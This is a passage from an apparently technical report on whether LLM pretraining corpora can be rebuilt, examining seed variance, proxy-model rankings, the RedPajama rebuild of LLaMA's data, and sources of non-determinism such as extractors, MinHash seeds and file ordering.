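Comparing trained models avoids having to judge whether a difference in the text matters, but it adds random variation. A number called the random seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds will get slightly different scores, so a gap between models trained on the original and rebuilt corpora is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between seeds.

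Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation of their scores was about 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 0.8 on the science questions in ARC-Challenge and 2.2 on COPA, which has only 100 questions. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, varied the data order as well. On most tasks, the standard deviation for their 1-billion-parameter models was as high as 2 points for some corpora.

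If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, two single runs on the same corpus could differ by about 2.2 points by chance. With five runs on each corpus, the two averages would rarely differ by more than 1 point by chance. The half-point gap between the smallest CLIP models trained on OpenAI's and LAION's data is therefore hard to interpret, as is the benchmark gap between LLaMA and its 2023 rebuild.

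*ReScraper* (2026) does this comparison properly for two methods of cleaning web pages, reporting five runs of a 400-million-parameter model on each method's corpus. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004. Every run on the better corpus scored higher than every run on the other, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Many researchers run each experiment only once. *SPICE* (2026) and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) both give computing costs as the reason for relying on single runs in their main experiments. A team with only one run can still roughly estimate the noise by comparing scores from the last few saved copies of the model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and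 the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last few saved copies of a single model. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of the last 30 copies of one model spanned 1.7 points.

Someone testing a rebuild should also decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, say 1 point, and then do enough runs to rule out a larger one. A result of "no significant difference" doesn't prove equivalence, because almost any two corpora will pass that test with one noisy run on each.

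*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) contains a partial example of what a faithful rebuild might achieve. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% through its training on DCLM and finished it three times on non-overlapping data. The three models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten benchmarks, though their scores on CommonsenseQA ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. This suggests that different documents selected by the same recipe can produce nearly identical averages, but the models shared most of their training, which would tend to make them alike.

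Two models with the same average accuracy can still answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters, all trained on the Pile. Accuracy was mostly stable, apart from two runs at the largest size. But models with different seeds agreed on individual answers with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It would therefore be unreasonable to reject a rebuilt corpus just because a model trained on it gives different answers from the original model. A better test would be whether those two models disagree more than two models trained on the original corpus with different seeds.

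### Using small models to compare datasets

Most rebuilders can't afford to train even one large model, so they train small ones on each corpus and assume the results will hold at larger sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tested this assumption by training models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora with three seeds, which took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better models with 1 billion parameters. A ranking based on models with 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight more complicated methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more accurate than ranking at a single size for the same amount of compute.

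For small models, the probability given to the correct answer is a more informative measure than accuracy. Small models fail many benchmark questions outright, so their accuracy hardly changes from one corpus to another. Magnusson and colleagues found that they could use this kind of measure to predict more than 80% of pairs correctly on several benchmarks, with 0.01% of the computing needed for the larger model. Heineman and colleagues got a similar improvement on a benchmark of maths problems, where switching from accuracy to a probability-based measure raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 51% to 90%.

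Training settings can also change the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared DCLM with a version with more duplicates removed. They trained 125-million-parameter models at two similar learning rates (the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters). DCLM did better at the lower rate and worse at the higher one. A rebuilder who used the same settings for both corpora could therefore find either one better, depending on the learning rate.

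Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate. When they did this, the small models' results ranked 23 datasets in nearly the same order as results from 1-billion-parameter models whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset, with a rank correlation above 0.95. They based these rankings on how well the models predicted text from the Pile. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that prediction of general text is a poor guide to performance on later tasks, so the method may be less useful for comparing benchmark performance.

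These studies all test which corpus is better, whereas a rebuilder wants to know whether two corpora are nearly the same. That is probably harder to determine with small models, because a good rebuild and its original will be more alike than most of the pairs in these experiments. An 80% success rate over 25 varied corpora may therefore overstate how well the method works for rebuilds. The largest models in both the Magnusson and the Wang comparisons also had only about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people want to reproduce.

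The DataDecide collection contains one pair of datasets that resembles an original and a rebuild. Magnusson and colleagues filtered the same web pages with DCLM's original quality classifier and with a reproduction of it, keeping the top 10% each time. They published the data and models for both, so anyone can see how much difference a retrained classifier makes.

### Which test each view needs

People who want the original data released need the overlap test, and only 100% recall and precision will satisfy them. Comparing content hashes is the easiest way to check this.

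People who would accept a working substitute only need to check that a model trained on the rebuilt dataset isn't much worse than the original model on the tasks they care about. It can be better, as Meta's CLIP models were. They should compare results on individual tasks as well as averages, and repeat the training with several seeds if their budget allows.

Supporters of the Open Source AI Definition also need to compare models, because its standard is a "substantially equivalent" system. For them, a large gap in either direction should count against equivalence. The person building the second model should have only the published code and Data Information, since the goal is to test whether these are enough. If the models differ, a classifier test could help find what the description left out, provided someone with access to the original data is willing to run it.

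The Definition doesn't name any of these tests, so two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the developer had met the standard.

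## The attempt to rebuild the LLaMA training data

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models trained only on publicly available data. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) named seven sources, described each in about a paragraph and listed its share of the training text. Meta did not release the corpus or the scripts that built it. Two months later, a group led by the company Together AI published RedPajama-V1, a rebuild based on those descriptions.

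The attempt to rebuild the LLaMA training data is the best-documented test of whether a prose description is enough to reconstruct a dataset, because *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) records where Meta's description was incomplete and what the team did instead. Rebuilding this data should have been easier than rebuilding CLIP's, because Meta named its sources and OpenAI did not.

### The web pages

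Two thirds of LLaMA's training text came from Common Crawl. Touvron and colleagues took five snapshots from 2017 to 2020 and ran them through the CCNet pipeline, which removes repeated lines and non-English pages and scores each page by how closely its wording resembles Wikipedia's. They then trained a classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest.

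Meta didn't name the five Common Crawl snapshots it used for LLaMA. The RedPajama team chose 2019-30, 2020-05, 2021-04, 2022-05 and 2023-06, where the second number is the week of the year. The last three are later than any Meta used, and they supply 61% of the rebuild's Common Crawl text, going by the file sizes that the programmer Simon Willison listed for each snapshot. The rebuild's Common Crawl text therefore includes pages about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Meta's snapshots could not contain, and nothing crawled in 2017 or 2018.

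The other two snapshots may not match Meta's either. Common Crawl published about 45 snapshots from 2017 to 2020. If Meta picked five of them at random, the chance that it picked at least one of these two is only about one in five.

Weber and colleagues' description of their own rebuild has a similar problem. They say they used the first snapshot of each year, but their list gives week 30 for 2019, which is in July, and Common Crawl had already published several snapshots that year. Anyone who followed the description instead of the list would download the wrong pages.

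Touvron and colleagues also left out the details of the classifier. The RedPajama team extracted 38 million links from a spring 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, fetched 300,000 of the linked pages and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. The team discarded every document that scored below 0.25, because this cut-off left about as much text as Meta had reported. Meta presumably trained its classifier on different pages and used a different cut-off.

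CCNet sorts pages into a "head", a "middle" and a "tail" according to their scores. Touvron and colleagues also didn't specify which of these groups they kept, writing only that they had filtered out low-quality content. Weber and colleagues don't include this gap in their list of uncertainties. The RedPajama team kept the head and middle.

### The other six sources

C4 was the easiest source because it was already a published dataset. The team downloaded the English version from Hugging Face and probably got the same documents that Meta used.

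For program code, both teams started with the GitHub files in Google's BigQuery database and kept projects with Apache, BSD or MIT licences. Touvron and colleagues then filtered files by line length and by the proportion of letters and digits, but gave no thresholds. The RedPajama team used rules similar to those for The Stack, an existing code dataset. It removed files with any line over 1,000 characters, an average line over 100 characters, or less than 25% letters and digits. It also kept only files with certain extensions, a rule that Touvron and colleagues don't mention. The list omits the extensions for Swift and Kotlin, two languages widely used for phone apps, so the rebuild has essentially no source files in either.

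Meta used Wikipedia dumps from June to August 2022, in 20 languages. The RedPajama team used a ready-made version from 20 March 2023. It would contain mostly the same articles, but with nine more months of edits.

For books, Meta combined Project Gutenberg with a collection called Books3 and removed any book that overlapped with another by more than 90%. The RedPajama team originally included both Books3 and PG19, a subset of Gutenberg, but took Books3 down because of copyright complaints. It looked for near-duplicates with SimHash, another hashing method.

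The last two sources were research papers from arXiv and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The team could follow Meta's description of both quite closely. For example, it removed comments and bibliographies from the papers and kept only the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites. Weber and colleagues list no uncertainties for either source, although Touvron and colleagues don't say when either was collected.

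Some of these differences come from the RedPajama team's choices, not from gaps in Meta's description. Touvron and colleagues gave the years of the web snapshots and the months of the Wikipedia dumps, but the RedPajama team chose later ones. It wanted to produce good open models as well as copy LLaMA's data, and recent text is more useful for producing good models. Because the team didn't always follow the parts of the description that were clear, RedPajama is an imperfect test of whether a corpus can be rebuilt from a written description.

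### Why the matching size proves little

Together AI compared the size of each part when it released the dataset. The table gives its figures in billions of tokens.

| Source | LLaMA (estimated) | RedPajama-V1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 852 | 878 | +3% |
| C4 | 190 | 175 | −8% |
| GitHub | 100 | 59 | −41% |
| arXiv | 33 | 28 | −15% |
| Stack Exchange | 27 | 20 | −26% |
| Books | 25 | 26 | +4% |
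| Wikipedia | 25 | 24 | −4% |
| Total | about 1,250 | about 1,210 | −3% |

Touvron and colleagues didn't publish token counts for each source, but their paper gives enough information to estimate them. Common Crawl supplied 67% of the 1.4 trillion tokens in the longest training runs, which made 1.10 passes over the Common Crawl data. That data therefore contained about 0.67 × 1.4 trillion ÷ 1.10, or 853 billion tokens.

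The totals and the Common Crawl figures are both close to LLaMA's. But the RedPajama team set its classifier's cut-off to make the Common Crawl part the right size, so the match in that part is no evidence that the classifier picked the right pages. The team could have matched the size by discarding pages at random.

The token counts in the two columns may come from different tokenizers. LLaMA's tokenizer splits every number into single digits, whereas the example code in *RedPajama-Data*, the project's software package, uses the tokenizer from another model, GPT-NeoX. C4 gives a rough idea of how much this could change the counts, which differ by 8% even though both teams probably had the same files. If the tokenizer explains that gap and affects other web pages equally, the rebuild's Common Crawl part would be about 950 billion tokens when counted with LLaMA's tokenizer, 12% larger than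 the original.

A rounded total can also stay the same when an entire source is lost. The dataset's current page on Hugging Face, *RedPajama Data 1T*, marks the books as defunct and lists only the six remaining sources. The total still rounds to 1.2 trillion tokens, because removing the books only lowered it from 1,210 billion to 1,184 billion. Books were 4.5% of what LLaMA trained on, and Meta considered them worth going through about twice.

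The largest mismatch is the 41% shortfall in GitHub data. Tokenizer differences alone can't explain a gap that large, so the team probably either filtered much more strictly than Meta or started with fewer files.

### The model trained on the rebuild

To test the corpus, Weber and colleagues trained RedPajama-INCITE-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, the same number as LLaMA-7B. It averaged 43.1 over 16 tasks from HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University. This was 4.1 points below LLaMA-7B and 1.0 point below Falcon-7B, another downloadable model of the time.

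The two models also differed in how they were trained. The team used Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose aging V100 chips don't support bf16, the 16-bit number format that developers usually choose for its wide range of values. The team had to use FP16, an older 16-bit format with a much narrower range. To keep training stable, it also lowered the peak learning rate to 0.00012, compared with 0.0003 for LLaMA-7B. Weber and colleagues suspect that both the number format and the mismatched data contributed to the lower scores.

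The model also had a different design. Together AI copied the architecture and tokenizer of Pythia-7B so that it could compare its data with the Pile, on which EleutherAI had trained Pythia (*RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens*, 2023). After 300 billion tokens, the amount Pythia had been trained on, the two models performed about equally well. Together AI concluded that its data was better after its model pulled ahead at 440 billion tokens, but by then the model had trained on almost 50% more text than Pythia. The comparison at 300 billion is fairer, although it puts the RedPajama model at some disadvantage because its learning rate was still high.

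Weber and colleagues noticed that, in the HELM results, their model fell behind on tasks scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to several possible answers, but did about as well as competing models on tasks where it had to write the answer itself. The comparison with Falcon fits this pattern well. The RedPajama model was 3.7 points behind on average on the four tasks that use probabilities, and nearly level on the other twelve.

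The pattern is weaker for LLaMA. The RedPajama model was 9.8 points behind on the four probability tasks but also 2.2 points behind on the rest. Two of the four involve ranking search results, and these two account for about 40% of the total gap. Weber and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to FP16, but they don't explain why a number format would affect one kind of task more than another.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. *OLMES* (2024), which proposes a standard way of evaluating language models, reports average scores of 62.8 for the RedPajama model and 66.9 for Falcon-7B on ten multiple-choice tests. This gap of 4.1 points, compared with 1 point on HELM, is consistent with the pattern.

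### The same data on other hardware

A second set of models helps separate the effects of data and hardware. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* describes models that Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu of Berkeley trained on RedPajama-V1 with Google's TPU-v4 chips. They copied LLaMA's architecture, learning-rate schedule and number of training steps. They call the dataset the only difference, though they also trained their own tokenizer.

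*LLM360* (2023), a paper on fully open language models, compares all three models on four benchmarks under the same conditions. The table shows those results next to the ones the developers reported.

| Tests | LLaMA-7B | OpenLLaMA-7B | RedPajama-INCITE-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 16 tasks (Weber and colleagues) | 47.2 | not tested | 43.1 |
| Four benchmarks (*LLM360*) | 49.7 | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| 21 scores on standard tasks (OpenLM Research) | 55 | 55 | not tested |

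OpenLM Research's figures indicate that the rebuilt data was as good as the original. Its 13-billion-parameter model also tied with LLaMA's, with both scoring 57. This would suggest that differences in hardware and training settings caused the whole gap on HELM.

The *LLM360* results, however, suggest that using LLaMA's training settings and more modern chips closed less than a third of the gap. The RedPajama model was 5.0 points behind LLaMA, and OpenLLaMA was still 3.6 points behind. Most of the remaining gap was on HellaSwag and MMLU. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, OpenLLaMA scored 30.5 and LLaMA 35.7.

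The *LLM360* comparison is probably the better guide, because OpenLM Research's average includes several tasks on which neither model did much better than guessing. On WiC, for example, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, LLaMA scored 50% and OpenLLaMA 51%, while guessing would give 50%. Such tasks bring the two models' averages closer together, whatever data the models were trained on. But MMLU is hard enough that both models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

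Weber and colleagues also report an apparent tie between LLaMA-7B and the RedPajama model, which both average 68.8 on eight tasks from a different test suite. The tie looks like the result of a mistake in one row. They list LLaMA's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, as 52.5%, but OpenLM Research measured 68% for the same model and got 52% only when it adjusted the scores for answer length. If 68% is correct, LLaMA was ahead by about 2 points.

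A third model gives weaker evidence in the same direction. LAION's *Introducing OpenLM* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from a different project with a similar name. The team trained it on A100 chips, with LLaMA's learning rate and a nearly identical architecture. It averaged 61 on 11 tasks, compared with 64 for LLaMA-7B, even though it had trained on 25% more text. Nearly half of the gap came from one set of Jeopardy questions. However, RedPajama made up only 73% of its training data, so the other 27% could have raised or lowered its score.

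The rebuilt corpus was therefore probably somewhat worse than the original for these tests, and Summit's old chips were probably only part of the problem. But each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of each gap. OpenLLaMA also differs from the RedPajama model in architecture, tokenizer and hardware, so the improvement from 44.7 to 46.1 has several possible causes.

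Geng and Liu's second version shows that a similar average score is weak evidence of similar training data. They kept RedPajama's Wikipedia, arXiv, book and Stack Exchange text but replaced the web pages and program code with two other datasets, RefinedWeb and StarCoder, which made the data less like LLaMA's. In the *LLM360* comparison, the new model's average of 48.2 was closer to LLaMA's than the first version's was, but its individual scores were further away. It scored 5.6 points higher than LLaMA on MMLU and 7.3 points lower on ARC, a set of science questions.

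The first version also did suspiciously well on two tasks, CB and WSC, which OpenLM Research left out of its results because the training data might have contained the answers. Anyone can search RedPajama-V1 for those questions, but people outside Meta can't check whether the original corpus also contained them.

### What became of the rebuild

RedPajama-V1 was far more useful as a dataset in its own right than as a copy of LLaMA's training data. People had downloaded it more than 190,000 times before Together AI released its successor. The Allen Institute for AI reused the arXiv and Stack Exchange parts in its Dolma dataset.

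The chip company Cerebras wanted to train a LLaMA-style model on the data, but its engineers found that some files were missing and much of the text was repeated. *SlimPajama* (2023) describes how they cleaned it. They first removed documents with fewer than 200 characters, apart from books and code, which cut 1.86% of the documents. They then used MinHash to remove near-duplicates within and between sources. In all, they cut 49.6% of the bytes and reduced the dataset from 1,210 billion tokens to 627 billion. Duplicates were most common in Common Crawl and GitHub.

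The missing files were presumably an error, but the duplicates arose partly because RedPajama-V1 followed Meta's description, which mentioned removing duplicates only within each source. LLaMA's own corpus may have been just as repetitive. C4 and the other web pages both came from Common Crawl, and CCNet processes each snapshot separately, so the same page could appear more than once, as it can in FineWeb. If so, removing the duplicates made SlimPajama less like Meta's corpus than RedPajama-V1 is, although it is a better dataset.

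The matching totals also look even less meaningful because a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens can contain 1.2 trillion tokens of distinct text or about half that, and Meta's description isn't detailed enough to tell which.

Other researchers built on the cleaned version. *SlimPajama-DC* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how different combinations of sources affect a model. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) mixed it with DCLM to train a model for about $160,000. Neither use required the data to match LLaMA's. Together AI itself stopped trying to match LLaMA's data. Its RedPajama-V2 is a huge pool of lightly processed web pages from 84 snapshots, with quality scores that users can filter by.

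### What Meta's code would have settled

Using Meta's paragraphs describing the training data, a skilled team assembled a corpus of about the same size from the same seven sources and trained a model that scored within about 5 points of LLaMA. The paragraphs lacked the detail needed to recover the same documents, except probably for C4, which someone else had already published. For the web pages that made up most of the corpus, the team had to choose the snapshots, the classifier and the cut-off itself.

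Weber and colleagues list six uncertainties, most of which Meta's scripts would probably have resolved. The Open Source AI Definition would have required Meta to publish those scripts. They should have contained the classifier's cut-off, the thresholds for GitHub files and the method for comparing books. They would also have included the names of the snapshots and Wikipedia dumps, unless Meta's engineers typed those in by hand when running the scripts.

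The classifier is the hardest item on the list to reproduce. Even with the code, without the trained classifier the team would have had to fetch pages that Wikipedia cites to train its own, and by 2023 some of those pages would have changed or disappeared. The team could also still have chosen newer snapshots over those from 2017 to 2020.

Meta never released the code that built LLaMA's training data, so nobody can test whether rerunning it would reproduce the original corpus. RedPajama-V1 is better suited to this test because its developers published the scripts that built it and content hashes for the files in all six remaining sources. Anyone who reruns the scripts can check the output against the original.

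## Whether the same code gives the same dataset twice

Even if a developer publishes its whole pipeline and someone else runs it on the same Common Crawl files, the output can differ from the original corpus. The cause is usually something outside the developer's own code, such as a newer version of a library, a different number of processors or an unrecorded random seed.

C4 is an early example of a full rerun. Google published the code that built it from the April 2019 snapshot, but not the text. A team led by the Allen Institute for AI (Dodge, Sap and colleagues) ran the code and put the result online. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the team's paper, explains that running the scripts cost thousands of dollars, so most people couldn't afford to build the corpus from the code. The team also published a version that skips C4's blocklist of offensive words, so people can see what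 the list removes.

The RedPajama team downloaded the copy of C4 that came from this rerun. The rerun shows that published code can be enough to produce a usable corpus. Outsiders could not check whether the new text matched the original exactly, because they did not have the original.

### Text extraction

The choice of text extractor can greatly change which pages end up in a corpus. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) extracted text from the same raw captures with three open-source programs (resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText) and ran the rest of the DCLM pipeline on each version. Of the pages that got through in at least one version, only 39% got through in more than one. The corpora also differed in size, with 193 billion tokens from resiliparse, 135 billion from trafilatura and 124 billion from jusText.

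The choice of extractor barely changed average benchmark scores. Small models trained on the resiliparse and trafilatura versions averaged 28.3 and 28.6 over three runs each, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0. Someone rebuilding the corpus with the wrong extractor could therefore match the original's average score with a quite different set of pages.

The difference does show up in a more specific test, on questions about Wikipedia tables. jusText usually drops tables, so it would lose the table of Saturn's moons. Resiliparse keeps the cells and separates them with spaces, while trafilatura converts tables to a simple markup and sometimes loses their contents. When the researchers added pages with tables to the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.9 with resiliparse's extraction of those pages, 3.7 with trafilatura's and 1.6 with jusText's.

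An extractor's effect also depends on the filters that follow it. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), which describes Nvidia's 6.3-trillion-token corpus, reports that jusText produced 39% more filtered text than trafilatura in Nvidia's pipeline but 8% less in the DCLM pipeline. Sometimes the extractor makes no difference to the final corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines "tarpits", pages that website owners generate to trap crawlers. Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 tarpit pages that consisted of little but links, so FineWeb's pipeline dropped them at extraction. Two other extractors kept the link text, but later filters removed the pages.

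These comparisons are all between different programs. Two versions of one program should differ much less, but anyone who wants to reproduce the same bytes still has to match the version and the settings. Li, Gardner and colleagues used resiliparse 0.14.5 to match DCLM. They ran trafilatura with its default settings, while Hugging Face turned on an option that favours precision when it built FineWeb, so a paper that only names trafilatura doesn't give enough detail to reproduce its output.

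Developers who start from Common Crawl's WET files avoid the problem, because they don't need to run an extractor. C4, Dolma and RedPajama-V1 were all built this way. However, the WET text makes somewhat worse training data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024), which introduced DCLM, reports that small models scored 20.7 when trained on text from the WET files, compared with 24.1 for text extracted with resiliparse and 24.5 with trafilatura.

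### Scores and cut-offs

A difference in extraction can affect every later stage. Suppose a language classifier gives an English page a score of 0.70, but only 0.62 when the extractor leaves in a Spanish menu. FineWeb, which uses a cut-off of 0.65, would keep the first version and discard the second, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

The classifier can change too. Su and colleagues used two language-identification programs, one with a cut-off of 0.3. Anyone rebuilding the dataset needs the same programs and model files, because a cut-off of 0.3 on one model is not equivalent to 0.3 on another.

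Small changes to a quality filter's cut-off greatly change the size of the corpus. In their biggest experiment, Li, Gardner and colleagues kept the top 11%, 15% or 18% of pages as ranked by DCLM's quality classifier, which left 386, 540 or 650 billion tokens. Keeping 15% instead of 11% made the corpus 40% larger.

When a cut-off is a percentage, such as the top 11%, whether a page is included depends on all the other pages. If one file fails to download, the score at the boundary shifts slightly. Nemotron-CC has the same problem because it sorts pages into 20 groups of about equal size for each classifier. A developer who selects by percentage should also publish the score at the boundary.

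Rounding can matter as much as the cut-off. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face rounded its classifier's scores to whole numbers and kept pages with a 3 or higher, so a page with an unrounded score of 2.6 got in. The code makes the rounding clear, but someone who read only "a score of at least 3" could apply it to the unrounded scores and would then build a smaller corpus.

Hardware can also change whether a page passes a filter. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips add numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. *OPEN-1B* warns that the "deterministic mode" in most machine learning software guarantees the same result only on the same machine. This is a minor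 problem for filtering because it affects only pages very close to a cut-off, but a pool of billions of pages will contain some.

### Near-duplicate removal with different seeds

Near-duplicate removal involves deliberate randomness, because a seed determines which hash functions MinHash uses. If the program divides the hashes into *b* groups, or bands, of *r* hashes each, it catches a pair of pages with similarity *s* with probability

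$$P(s)=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With FineWeb's MinHash settings of 14 bands of 8 hashes, two pages with a similarity of 0.75 have about a 77% chance of being flagged as duplicates. Changing 14 well-separated words in a 500-word page would leave the old and new versions about that similar, because each changed word alters five of the five-word sequences.

If two people run this program with the same settings but independent seeds, the probability that exactly one run detects the pair is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%. In that case, one corpus contains both pages and the other contains only one.

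Both runs catch the pair about 60% of the time. FineWeb's program keeps a random page from each group of duplicates, so in half of these cases, or about 30% of the time, the two runs would keep different pages. Adding the 35% chance that only one run catches the pair gives a 65% chance that the two corpora treat it differently.

More hash functions make the boundary sharper. Hugging Face compares its 112 hashes with the 9,000 used for RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20). The table applies the formula to both settings and shows how often two runs with independent seeds would disagree about whether a pair is a duplicate.

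| Similarity of the pair | FineWeb: caught | FineWeb: runs disagree | RefinedWeb: caught | RefinedWeb: runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 33% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 49% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 35% | 76% | 36% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 14% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 99% | 2% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

RefinedWeb's deduplication settings narrow the range of similarities in which chance matters, but they don't reduce its effect on pairs of documents with a similarity of 0.75. Hugging Face thought the savings in computing and storage justified its less precise settings.

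The share of a corpus that would change depends on how many pairs fall in the middle range, which the formula can't predict, so 65% is not an estimate of that share. Many pages have no near-duplicates. Exact copies always match, and it hardly matters which one the program keeps, because only the address and date differ. Fixing the seed and the order of the documents removes both effects, as long as the rebuilder also uses the same implementation.

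### Order and grouping

Many programs remove duplicates by keeping the first copy they read. This involves no random choice, but which copy stays depends on the order of the files. In its first attempt at FineWeb, Hugging Face started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, removing any page that matched one in a newer snapshot. The oldest snapshots lost more than 90% of their text. If the team had started with the oldest snapshot, the newer ones would presumably have lost much of their text instead.

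The order can affect the dataset's quality as well as its contents. Hugging Face trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot that remained and another on text from the 90% it had removed, and the model trained on the removed text performed better.

The DCLM pipeline removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text the program has already seen. The program drops any new passage that appears to be in the record. Occasionally it drops text that is new, and these errors depend on all the text that came before. Someone who rebuilds the dataset but reads the files in a different order will therefore keep different passages and get different errors. Li, Fang and colleagues found that this method and MinHash produced models that scored within 0.2 points of each other, so the choice matters far more for an exact copy than for a working substitute.

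Grouping affects how many duplicates remain. A large corpus rarely fits in one machine's memory, so developers split it into parts and remove duplicates only within each part. Su and colleagues estimate that removing near-duplicates across each whole corpus would shrink DCLM from 3.8 trillion tokens to 1.0 trillion and FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion to 0.2 trillion. A rebuilder with bigger machines who used fewer, larger parts would get a much smaller dataset from the same method.

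Deduplication chooses arbitrarily which near-duplicate to keep, so some near-duplicates remained when Li, Gardner and colleagues merged the corpora from their three extractors. If one run keeps page A and drops its near-duplicate B, and another does the opposite, the merged corpus contains both. A second round of near-duplicate removal cut 7–8% of the tokens.

### Seeds and processors

Recording the seed doesn't always make a dataset reproducible. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used a recorded seed to generate test programs with deliberate errors. But the script stored some of the possible replacements in a Python set, and Python orders text in sets using a second seed, which normally changes every time a program starts and which nobody had recorded.

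The test files for two of their models had identical errors in operators such as "+" and "<", but only 26.7% of the programs with changed variable names matched, and only 45.2% of those with changed numbers. The researchers later fixed the script by sorting the replacements first, but they could not regenerate the original files, so they published those files as the official version. Although this was a benchmark, a training-data pipeline that stores web addresses or file names in the same kind of set can have the same problem.

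The same project shows how the number of processors can determine which documents a model sees. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of an Nvidia code dataset that comes in 78 files. Their program shuffled the files with a fixed seed and assigned them in turn to four processors, each of which read its files from the top until training stopped. The training set therefore consisted of the first 3,000 documents in each of four files. With two processors, it would have consisted of the first 6,000 documents in each of two files, and only half of the documents would have been the same.

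The team worked this out by replaying the data stream. It had not recorded the order of the files for another set of runs, on a different machine. Outsiders also need permission to download the dataset, and the team doesn't redistribute it, so it repeated its main comparisons on an openly licensed one.

Such problems are avoidable. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn define the order of the training data before dividing it among processors. The order depends only on the training seed and the corpus manifests, so a cluster and a single machine read the same passages in the same sequence. They also replaced Python's text hashes, which can change, with SHA-256 hashes, which are the same everywhere. They note that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip can produce three different random sequences from one seed, so a release must also name the random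 number generator.

### Classifiers that learned from a language model

A missing quality classifier is a much bigger obstacle to rebuilding a dataset than a missing random seed. Li, Fang and colleagues found that changing details of the filtering model could raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU from 35% to 44%. Retraining a missing classifier is especially uncertain when the original was trained on labels from another model.

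Hugging Face trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier on about 450,000 ratings by Llama-3-70B, making 20 passes over them, and kept the version that did best on 45,000 held-out pages. It reached an F1 score of 82% at identifying pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher. (F1 combines the share of selected pages that had such a rating with the share of all such pages that the classifier selected.) A second classifier could reach the same score but make its errors on different pages.

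Hugging Face published the classifier, so a rebuilder doesn't have to retrain it. If it had published only the ratings, a rebuilder could have trained a similar classifier, but with only the prompt, they would first have had to generate new ratings with Llama, adding another source of variation.

Su and colleagues collected new ratings of the pages Hugging Face had used from two other language models, one from Mistral and one from Nvidia. They trained a classifier on each set of ratings and combined both with DCLM's classifier, giving every page the highest of its three scores. They wanted classifiers that favored different pages because the existing filters each found only about 10% of the high-quality text. Those differences help in collecting more text, but they also suggest that someone rebuilding a corpus can't expect to get the same pages with a different rating model. The team released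 both new classifiers.

### Machine-written text

Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter language model, generated 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens. Su and colleagues used it to rewrite low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and to turn high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. Someone rebuilding the dataset can download the same model and use the same prompts, but will get different text.

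Runs can differ because the model picks each token at random from a list of likely ones. Su and colleagues set the temperature to 0.5, which favours the likelier tokens, and top-p to 0.9, which limits the choice to the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Suppose the model gives one word a 60% chance and another 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 69% and 31%. Two independent runs would then choose the same word 57% of the time. If a passage contained 20 such choices, the chance of two identical versions would be about 1 in 66,000. The versions also differ more after the first mismatch, because the model bases each new token on everything it has written so far.

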